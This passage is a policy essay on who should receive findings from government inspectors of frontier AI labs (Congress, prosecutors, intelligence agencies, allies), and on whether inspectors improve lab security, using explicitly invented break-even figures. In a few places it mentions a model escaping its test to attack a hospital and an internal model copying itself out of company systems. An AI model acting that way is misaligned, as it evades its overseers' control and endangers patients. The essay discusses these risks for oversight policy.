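Officials who receive the finding may want to use it for something other than protecting hospitals. Banking law allows much of this. The Justice Department's *Information Sharing Between Supervisory Agencies Under the Right to Financial Privacy Act* concludes that the OCC may give its examination reports on a failed bank to the FDIC, which winds up such banks, even when the FDIC is not acting as a supervisor. A report meant to help a bank fix its problems could therefore help the FDIC sue the people who ran the bank.

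The hospital finding could interest the police. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. If the model had escaped its test and reached a real hospital, the FBI might want the file as evidence against the lab. Engineers who expected this would probably tell the inspector less.

Procurement officers at the Pentagon, for example, might cite the finding that the model is skilled at hacking as a reason to exclude the lab from contracts, or they might ask the lab for a version that keeps the skill. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led to fears that officials will use what they know about a lab to pressure it, and either action would strengthen those fears.

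Intelligence agencies might want the flaw to stay unfixed. The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. An inspector who reported the flaw to get it fixed could instead give the NSA a new way into foreign networks, while American hospitals remained exposed to anyone else who found it.

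Congress could allow each recipient to use a finding only for the purpose for which it was shared. This limit would be easiest to justify for procurement, since the Pentagon can test a model itself before buying it. A complete ban on use by prosecutors would be hard to defend if the file showed that someone had knowingly put patients in danger. Congress could instead require prosecutors to get a court order for the file, as they often must for other private records. An NSA analyst can't unlearn a flaw, so the law should require the inspecting agency to warn the software maker before or at the same time as it tells the NSA.

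### Congress

The Freedom of Information Act provides that its exemptions give agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. Agencies generally apply this rule to each chamber and its committees, but treat a letter from an individual member as an ordinary public request.

*Ashland Oil, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a 1976 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, shows that an agency's willingness to share information with a legislator can depend on the capacity in which the legislator asks. In October 1975 Representative John Moss, writing as a member of Congress, asked the Federal Trade Commission for data on Ashland Oil's natural gas reserves. The Commission turned him down under the Freedom of Information Act. About three weeks later he asked again as chairman of a House subcommittee, and the Commission agreed.

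All parties agreed that the reserve estimates were a trade secret of great competitive value. The Commission told Ashland ten days before it planned to hand them over, giving the company time to sue and get a temporary court order. Other companies had not sued, and the Commission delivered their data on schedule.

Ashland relied on a law that forbade the Commission to make trade secrets public, and argued that Congress would inevitably publish them. Two of the three judges found no substantial evidence that the subcommittee would publish the estimates, and upheld a ruling that courts must presume committees will act responsibly. The law therefore did not stop the Commission from giving Congress trade secrets in response to a subpoena or a formal request. Judge MacKinnon dissented because he thought the government had relied solely on a subpoena that broke House rules, but he agreed that the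 law allowed the Commission to obey a valid one.

The court did not decide what would happen if a committee clearly intended to publish a secret. In a later case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation*, the D.C. Circuit read its precedents as meaning that the Commission may not deny Congress confidential documents, including trade secrets, and confirmed that giving them to Congress does not count as making them public. These rulings interpret the Commission's own statute, but a court would probably reason similarly about an AI inspectorate unless Congress had written a different rule.

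A committee could therefore probably get the whole hospital file, including the attack code. The lab could ask the committee to accept less, but only if it knew about the request. In the Owens-Corning case, one D.C. Circuit judge wrote separately to defend a condition that the Commission immediately telephone and write to the owner of a secret when Congress asked for that secret. An AI inspection law should include the same condition. The president could also resist the request by claiming executive privilege, which protects some confidential material in the executive branch. Such disputes usually end in a negotiated compromise.

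After giving a file to Congress, the agency could still refuse a journalist's request for it, because sharing a record with Congress does not generally open it to the public. But little could be done to a member who revealed the file, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause prevents prosecutors and private parties from taking members to court over their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed the rest in its record. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the clause protected him and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging for a private publisher to print the papers.

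The Speech or Debate Clause would protect a senator who read the attack code aloud at a hearing, so the lab could not sue the senator for the loss of its secrets. The clause would probably not protect a senator who emailed the code to a reporter. The Senate can punish its own members, but expelling one takes a two-thirds vote.

Legislators rarely need attack code. The inspectors' conclusion and the number of hospitals at risk would be enough for them to decide whether to pay for better defences or change the law. If a committee suspected the inspectors of exaggerating, a few technically trained staff could read the file at the agency and report back.

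Congress has already begun asking about AI safety records, as it did in August over CAISSI's unpublished assessments. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill described in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026), would go further and require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and relevant committees whenever it received a report of a serious incident. Democrats are about to chair the committees that can issue subpoenas, so an inspectorate should expect requests for its files soon after it opens.

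### Foreign governments

Foreign hospitals that use the software would need the warning as much as American ones. Other countries already want this kind of information. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier Mythos model in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

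Governments have several ways to share such material, and they give the decision to different people.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Condition on the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision (12 USC 3109) | The US bank regulator, if sharing would not harm US interests | Where necessary, a promise of confidentiality as far as its own law allows |
| Foreign-investment reviews (50 USC 4565(c)) | The committee's chair, the Treasury secretary | Suitable confidentiality and classification rules |
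| US and UK AI institutes | The institutes, within the limits of their agreements with labs | Depends on those agreements |
| EU AI Act (Article 78) | The European Commission or a member state | A formal arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality |

Bank regulators do much of their sharing in supervisory colleges, in which the regulator in a large bank's home country meets regularly with regulators from other countries where the bank operates. They know each other and supervise the same bank, so they can pass on warnings quickly. PolicyRisk's *Cooperation with Foreign Supervisors* sets out the American conditions for sharing. The weak point is the promise of confidentiality, which a foreign court or parliament might be able to override. OpenAI sells its models in most of the world, so a college for AI labs would also need a small inner group to handle anything more sensitive than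 an inspection's conclusion.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States is a closer match. It reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and so collects business secrets that also matter for national security. The law exempts what companies file from the Freedom of Information Act and forbids officials to publish it, but lets them share it with Congress. Since 2018 the chair has also been able to give allied governments information important to a security review, to the extent national security requires. The company can't veto this, but it does know which official is responsible. The drawback for AI is that this official is a cabinet member, who might withhold a warning from an ally to win concessions in trade talks.

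The American and British AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to share information about the abilities and risks of advanced models. Later that year they jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the companies had supplied voluntarily. An American inspectorate with legal powers would not need a lab's consent, but its agreement with Britain would have to cover material the lab had been forced to show.

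If the inspector worked for the European Commission, Article 78 of the AI Act would allow the hospital finding to go to regulators outside the EU. Within the EU, 27 national governments could receive the warning. Authorities must consult the national authority that supplied the information before they disclose a narrow class of secrets about AI systems that police and border agencies use, but that rule would not cover the hospital finding.

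American export law could block some sharing with allies. The June export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an unpublished letter that required licences before any foreign person could use the models, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the government can also treat giving a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Showing the attack code to a British official on loan to the inspectorate in Washington might therefore need a licence or an exemption, though telling that official the conclusion probably would not.

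### Whether labs may give models to other governments

An allied government might prefer to test the model itself. Whether the lab may allow this became a diplomatic issue in September 2026, after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones.

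On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed the models (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

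But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American testers may have finished testing that model first, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official claimed.

The dispute eased within three weeks. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal by Washington. The institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other models. But Narayan conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology can't assume such access is permanent (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

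These events do not settle Conner's question of whether the unpublished American framework bars companies from giving models to other governments. The executive order behind the framework contains no such ban, but it lets officials help choose the "trusted partners" who get a model after the government's review of up to 30 days. A company that joined the framework might therefore have agreed to make AISI wait or to exclude it. A company that had not joined would probably be free to share its models, unless the Commerce Department sent it a letter like the one in June, but sharing them would risk angering the White House.

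RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving from open politics into national security. If so, an American inspector's report could sometimes be the only early warning an ally gets, and the US government would decide whether to share it.

Deciding whether to warn a rival state is harder. Chinese hospitals may use the same software, and a warning could also keep Beijing from mistaking an attack by an escaped AI agent for an American one. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents. It was not yet working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The same article reports that the United States and nine partners promised in a new declaration to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive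 AI technology. The channel is compatible with that promise if it carries conclusions and not attack code. Even the name of the software could help Chinese hackers attack hospitals elsewhere, so the agency should normally wait until a fix is available before giving Beijing the name.

### Who should get the details

Each office that receives a finding adds people who could leak it. Suppose 20 people know about the hospital finding, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it before the software maker fixes the flaw. The chance of a leak is about 2%. If the agency also tells 30 people at other federal agencies, 15 in Congress and 25 in allied governments, the chance rises to about 9%. But if only ten of those 70 people receive the attack code, the chance that the code leaks is about 3%. These figures are invented, and a leak may be much more likely from a committee hearing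 than from an office at CISA.

A leaked conclusion would embarrass the lab and might make thieves more interested in its model, but criminals could use leaked attack code the same day. This is a strong argument for giving most recipients only the conclusion.

AISI has shown that a government can publish useful conclusions without the technical details. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of the institute's tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. Legislators could act on these findings, which would give hackers little help.

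A hospital's security team could do little with such a summary, because it needs to know which software to disconnect or update. The warning should go to anyone who can fix the flaw or protect an exposed network. The attack code should go only to the few people who must reproduce the attack to test a repair. Training details should rarely, if ever, leave the lab, since neither group needs them.

Originator consent would help keep the details with those people. Under this rule, a recipient must get permission from whoever supplied the information before passing it on. Intelligence agencies mark some of their reports this way, and allied services generally expect the same of each other. The rule lets the supplier track who has the file and makes it harder for others to use a safety finding for procurement or spying. It also encourages sharing, because the inspectorate can give CISA the attack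 code without worrying that it will reach the Pentagon.

The danger is that the originator refuses or takes too long to answer. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that American agencies had shared too little information to piece together what they knew. Bank regulators have sometimes been very strict about disclosure. Mondaq's *Dodd Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information* describes a 1997 letter in which the OCC forbade a Florida bank to show its examination reports even to a judge in private.

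Much also depends on who counts as the originator. If the lab did, it could block the warning to the hospitals, and OpenAI's month of silence about the Medicare portal suggests that even a company with no wish to hide anything might hold back a warning for too long. The inspectorate should therefore hold the right of consent, and the lab should get notice and a chance to object. A recipient should need consent to share the attack code and the training details, but should be free to pass the warning to anyone running the software. The inspectorate could have 24 hours to answer a request for the attack code, and if it missed that deadline, an official outside the agency would decide. These rules would bind Congress only if Congress agreed to them.

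An ally that received only the inspectorate's conclusion would have to take it on trust, and might suspect Washington of exaggerating a risk to keep a powerful model out of foreign hands, or of playing one down to protect an American company. Letting AISI test the model through an interface would give Britain its own evidence without sending the weights, the attack code or the training details abroad. The British testers could still learn how to make the model attack hospitals, so their access would need the same limits as the American inspector's.

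## Whether inspectors raise or lower a lab's overall security

Inspectors create new ways for secrets to leak from a lab, but they may also make the lab fix weaknesses that a thief would otherwise exploit. A rough calculation can show how much they would have to improve security to offset the risk they add.

### A break-even calculation

All the numbers in this model are invented. Suppose a lab has 500 insiders, each with a 0.02% chance per year of causing a theft. Together they account for 0.10 expected thefts a year, or one every ten years. Outside hackers account for another 0.10, so the total is 0.20.

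The government then sends ten inspectors, who each have access to five times as much as a typical insider. If risk rises in proportion to access, each inspector has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a theft, and the ten together add 0.01 expected thefts a year. The files their agency keeps add another 0.01. To offset this added risk, the inspectors must prevent 0.02 expected thefts a year, or 10% of the original risk.

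| Case | Original thefts per year | Added by inspection | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10% |
| All files stay at the lab | 0.20 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Inspectors see 20 times as much as an insider | 0.20 | 0.05 | 25% |
| Both of these changes | 0.20 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Outside hackers are four times as dangerous | 0.50 | 0.02 | 4% |
| The lab is already well protected | 0.04 | 0.02 | 50% |

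Inspectors are most likely to improve security at a lab that is easy to steal from. At a well-protected lab, they would have to halve the remaining risk to make up for the risk they add. But such a lab would probably also limit what an inspector could take, so a smaller reduction may be enough.

Inspectors add risk as soon as they arrive, while repairs take time. If inspectors cut the original risk by 20%, but only after two years, the lab would need four years to break even.

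### What the average hides

The model treats each lab separately, but one agency might hold files on several. Suppose hackers have a 1% chance each year of stealing an agency's files on five labs all at once. Each lab's expected loss is still 0.01 thefts a year. But if five separate agencies each held one lab's files and had an independent 1% chance of a breach, the chance of losing all five sets in one year would be one in ten billion.

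How much worse a joint loss would be than a single one depends on what the files contain. A thief who already has the best model's weights gains less from a second set. But a foreign state with all five labs' security plans could break into every lab before any of them had changed its defences. Keeping each lab's files on a separate system with separate keys would make a joint loss less likely. A flaw that a shared agency's inspectors find at one lab may also lead to repairs at the other four, an advantage the model omits.

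The model also counts every theft equally. Suppose half of the original 0.20 thefts involve weights, and losing weights does ten times as much harm as losing anything else. Inspectors who can't access the weights would break even by reducing the original harm by less than 2%. But if the documents they lose help a foreign state steal the weights, each loss could do as much harm as a weight theft, which would raise the break-even point to about 18%.

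### How secure the labs are now

Labs say little about where they stand on RAND's five-level scale. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 Google document that described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with level 2, which is meant to stop a capable lone hacker. Anthropic writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it hopes and expects to stay "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

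Two outside estimates are only slightly more specific, and both are informed guesses. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic's security team, guessed that most labs were between levels 2 and 3. More recently, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders but not the strongest states.

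Several break-ins in 2026 suggest that even level 3 may be too high a rating. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July with the help of an Anthropic model. From there they reached internal systems, including the company's main code repository. In late October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

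Anthropic also learned from an outside tip in April that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used models that weren't part of their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, though Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. Nobody took weights or customer data.

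Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had already infiltrated them, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article offers no proof. If he is right, the risk before inspectors arrive is much higher than in the model, and ten more insiders matter less. But a counter-intelligence service would be better placed than an AI inspector to find the spies.

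### Known weaknesses that nobody fixed

Inspectors could reduce risk without discovering any new problems. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had warned the company's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Most of OpenAI's code was in one repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. Three of them said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test models. OpenAI says it now does, that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict limits on access, and that the main repository does not contain model weights.

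In the model, if half of the insider risk came from people seeing material they did not need, closing off that material would prevent 0.05 thefts a year, a 25% cut that is well above the 10% threshold. But a repair counts as a benefit of inspections only if the lab would not have made it anyway. OpenAI has started to act without inspectors, and reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. If inspectors had led the lab to close off the material one year sooner, the benefit would offset two and a half years of the risk they add.

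Labs have a reason to postpone security work. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", NDTV reports. Ladish guessed that level 5 security might cost a third of a lab's budget, which would put a careful lab at a disadvantage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry reach roughly level 4 before its models can automate the work of top research teams, but says Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations by itself. The company thinks its models might be able to automate that work as soon as early 2027, while its target for a broad set of security improvements is July 2027.

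Inspectors could ease this problem if a law set the same security standard for every leading American lab and let inspectors order repairs. Without that power, they might become another group whose warnings management sets aside. Even with it, American labs would still worry about foreign competitors that did not have to meet the standard.

### Help with the highest levels

Companies can probably reach level 3 without becoming something like an intelligence agency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs may need support from the national security community to protect algorithmic insights at levels 4 and 5. Their measures include stricter vetting, shielded rooms, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to disrupt work more than protecting weights does, because know-how is harder to confine.

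This is a good argument for government help but a weaker one for inspectors. Intelligence agencies could warn a lab about a spy's methods, vet its key staff or imitate a foreign state's attack without keeping officials there permanently. AI Frontiers suggests much the same, and points to an Energy Department programme that already shares information about threats with companies that run critical infrastructure. Labs can also hire some of the expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA.

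Having the same officials advise a lab on security and inspect it could make both jobs harder. A lab might hide a weakness from an adviser who could punish it, and an official who had designed the lab's defences would be a poor judge of whether they worked. The government could assign different people to each job, though that would give more people inside access.

### Evidence from banks, nuclear sites and defence contractors

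*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a team of federal examiners inside each leading lab, who would check, among other things, whether safeguards protect models from theft. It cites banks, nuclear plants and weapons factories as precedents and calls the approach proven, but gives no figures on how much examiners reduced theft in those industries.

Research on banks offers some evidence that inspectors could improve a lab's security. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks elsewhere. The banks that got extra attention made less risky loans and had less volatile results, without growing more slowly or earning less. Close supervision can therefore change how a company behaves. But the study measured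 financial risk, which is much easier to measure than security because break-ins can go undetected.

Nuclear plants provide more direct evidence about security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends mock attackers to test whether a plant's guards can stop them. In the 1990s these exercises exposed serious weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested, and later rounds produced far fewer failures. Inspection probably explains some of the improvement, but the commission also tightened its security rules after the attacks of September 2001, and plant operators know roughly when a test is coming.

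Resident officials can fail to keep a site secure, as happened at the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee. In July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the building that stores weapons-grade uranium. A contractor ran the site, overseen by federal officials who worked there. The Energy Department's inspector general found that security equipment had gone unrepaired and that federal oversight had missed or failed to correct early signs of trouble. Officials had adopted an "eyes on, hands off" approach, which discouraged them from intervening. AI inspectors might also fail to improve a lab's security if they could only observe.

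The Pentagon also has staff inside weapons factories, but they mostly check quality, cost and delivery. Chinese hackers still stole designs for the F-35 fighter. Ladish says they went after less secure companies in the project and used those to reach others. An AI lab has similar weak points in its cloud providers and contractors, so inspectors who stayed in its headquarters might miss them. Letting companies check themselves has not worked well either. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited contractors that kept sensitive data on their own networks and found that they had not consistently applied the required protections.

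### Inspectors who check models

An inspector who studies whether an AI model deceives its users does little to stop thieves. If four of the ten inspectors in the calculation checked security and six checked AI models, and each brought an equal share of the added risk, the security inspectors would need to cut theft by only 4% to offset the risk they added. The other six would add 0.012 expected thefts a year, and their work would have to justify that risk in other ways, such as by finding a dangerous model or an accident the lab had not reported.

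The two groups also need different access, so neither has to see everything. But the framework would give its examiners full access to facilities and AI models, which is closer to the model's 25% case than to its starting assumptions.

Inspecting for security and inspecting for safety overlap when a lab uses AI agents. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model used inside a company could itself become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. Checking whether the lab can see what its agents are doing would help both to prevent theft and to improve safety. This is hard to check from outside. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully said which internal systems a compromised model could reach. An inspector could look at the system permissions to find out.

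### How a lab might change its habits

A lab that admitted inspectors would have to decide which files each of them needed and record what they opened. It could then apply the same controls to its staff. Anthropic, for example, leaves details that might help attackers out of its public security roadmap, but shares the complete version with all full-time employees. Preparing for inspectors might lead a lab to ask whether all its employees need such a document.

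Anthropic is already improving its records, and by January 2027 it wants central logs of all its critical AI development. AI systems would search these logs for signs of theft or sabotage by people or models. Inspectors could also use the logs, and the lab could use them to catch a dishonest inspector. But keeping all these records in one place would make them a valuable target for thieves.

Staff might write less down once inspectors are present. This would leave fewer documents for a spy to copy, but the harm to security would probably outweigh that small gain. If an engineer mentions a flaw only in conversation and then leaves the company, nobody may remember to fix it. Investigators would also have fewer records to work from after a break-in. Some employees might move sensitive discussions to private messaging apps that the lab cannot protect. Staff would have less reason to keep problems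 out of the lab's records if inspectors could not punish the lab for a weakness it had recorded promptly and was fixing on schedule.

Inspection also takes up the time of the people who fix security flaws. If a security team of 100 spent a tenth of its hours answering inspectors' questions, the lab would lose the equivalent of ten security engineers. Hired hackers might find many of the same flaws with less disruption. OpenAI seems to think they are useful, since it announced on 2 November that it would work with Cathedral, the firm that had just broken into Anthropic, to test OpenAI's defences. If such tests cut the original risk from 0.20 to 0.16, inspectors who came afterwards would need to remove 12.5% of the remaining risk.

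### Measuring the effect

Officials could not tell whether inspectors had helped by counting thefts. At the model's rate, six labs would suffer about 1.2 thefts a year in total, so a 10% reduction in thefts would prevent about one every eight years. Even if officials knew about every theft, they would need centuries of records to distinguish that reduction from chance.

Mock attacks would give an answer sooner. The government could start inspections at three of six labs, chosen at random, and hire the same team of hackers to attack all six before the inspectors arrived and again a year later. If the hackers' success rate fell much more at the inspected labs, that would be reasonable evidence that inspection had improved their defences. The agency would also have to test its own security, by having hackers attack its files and having testers pose as foreign recruiters and approach its inspectors.
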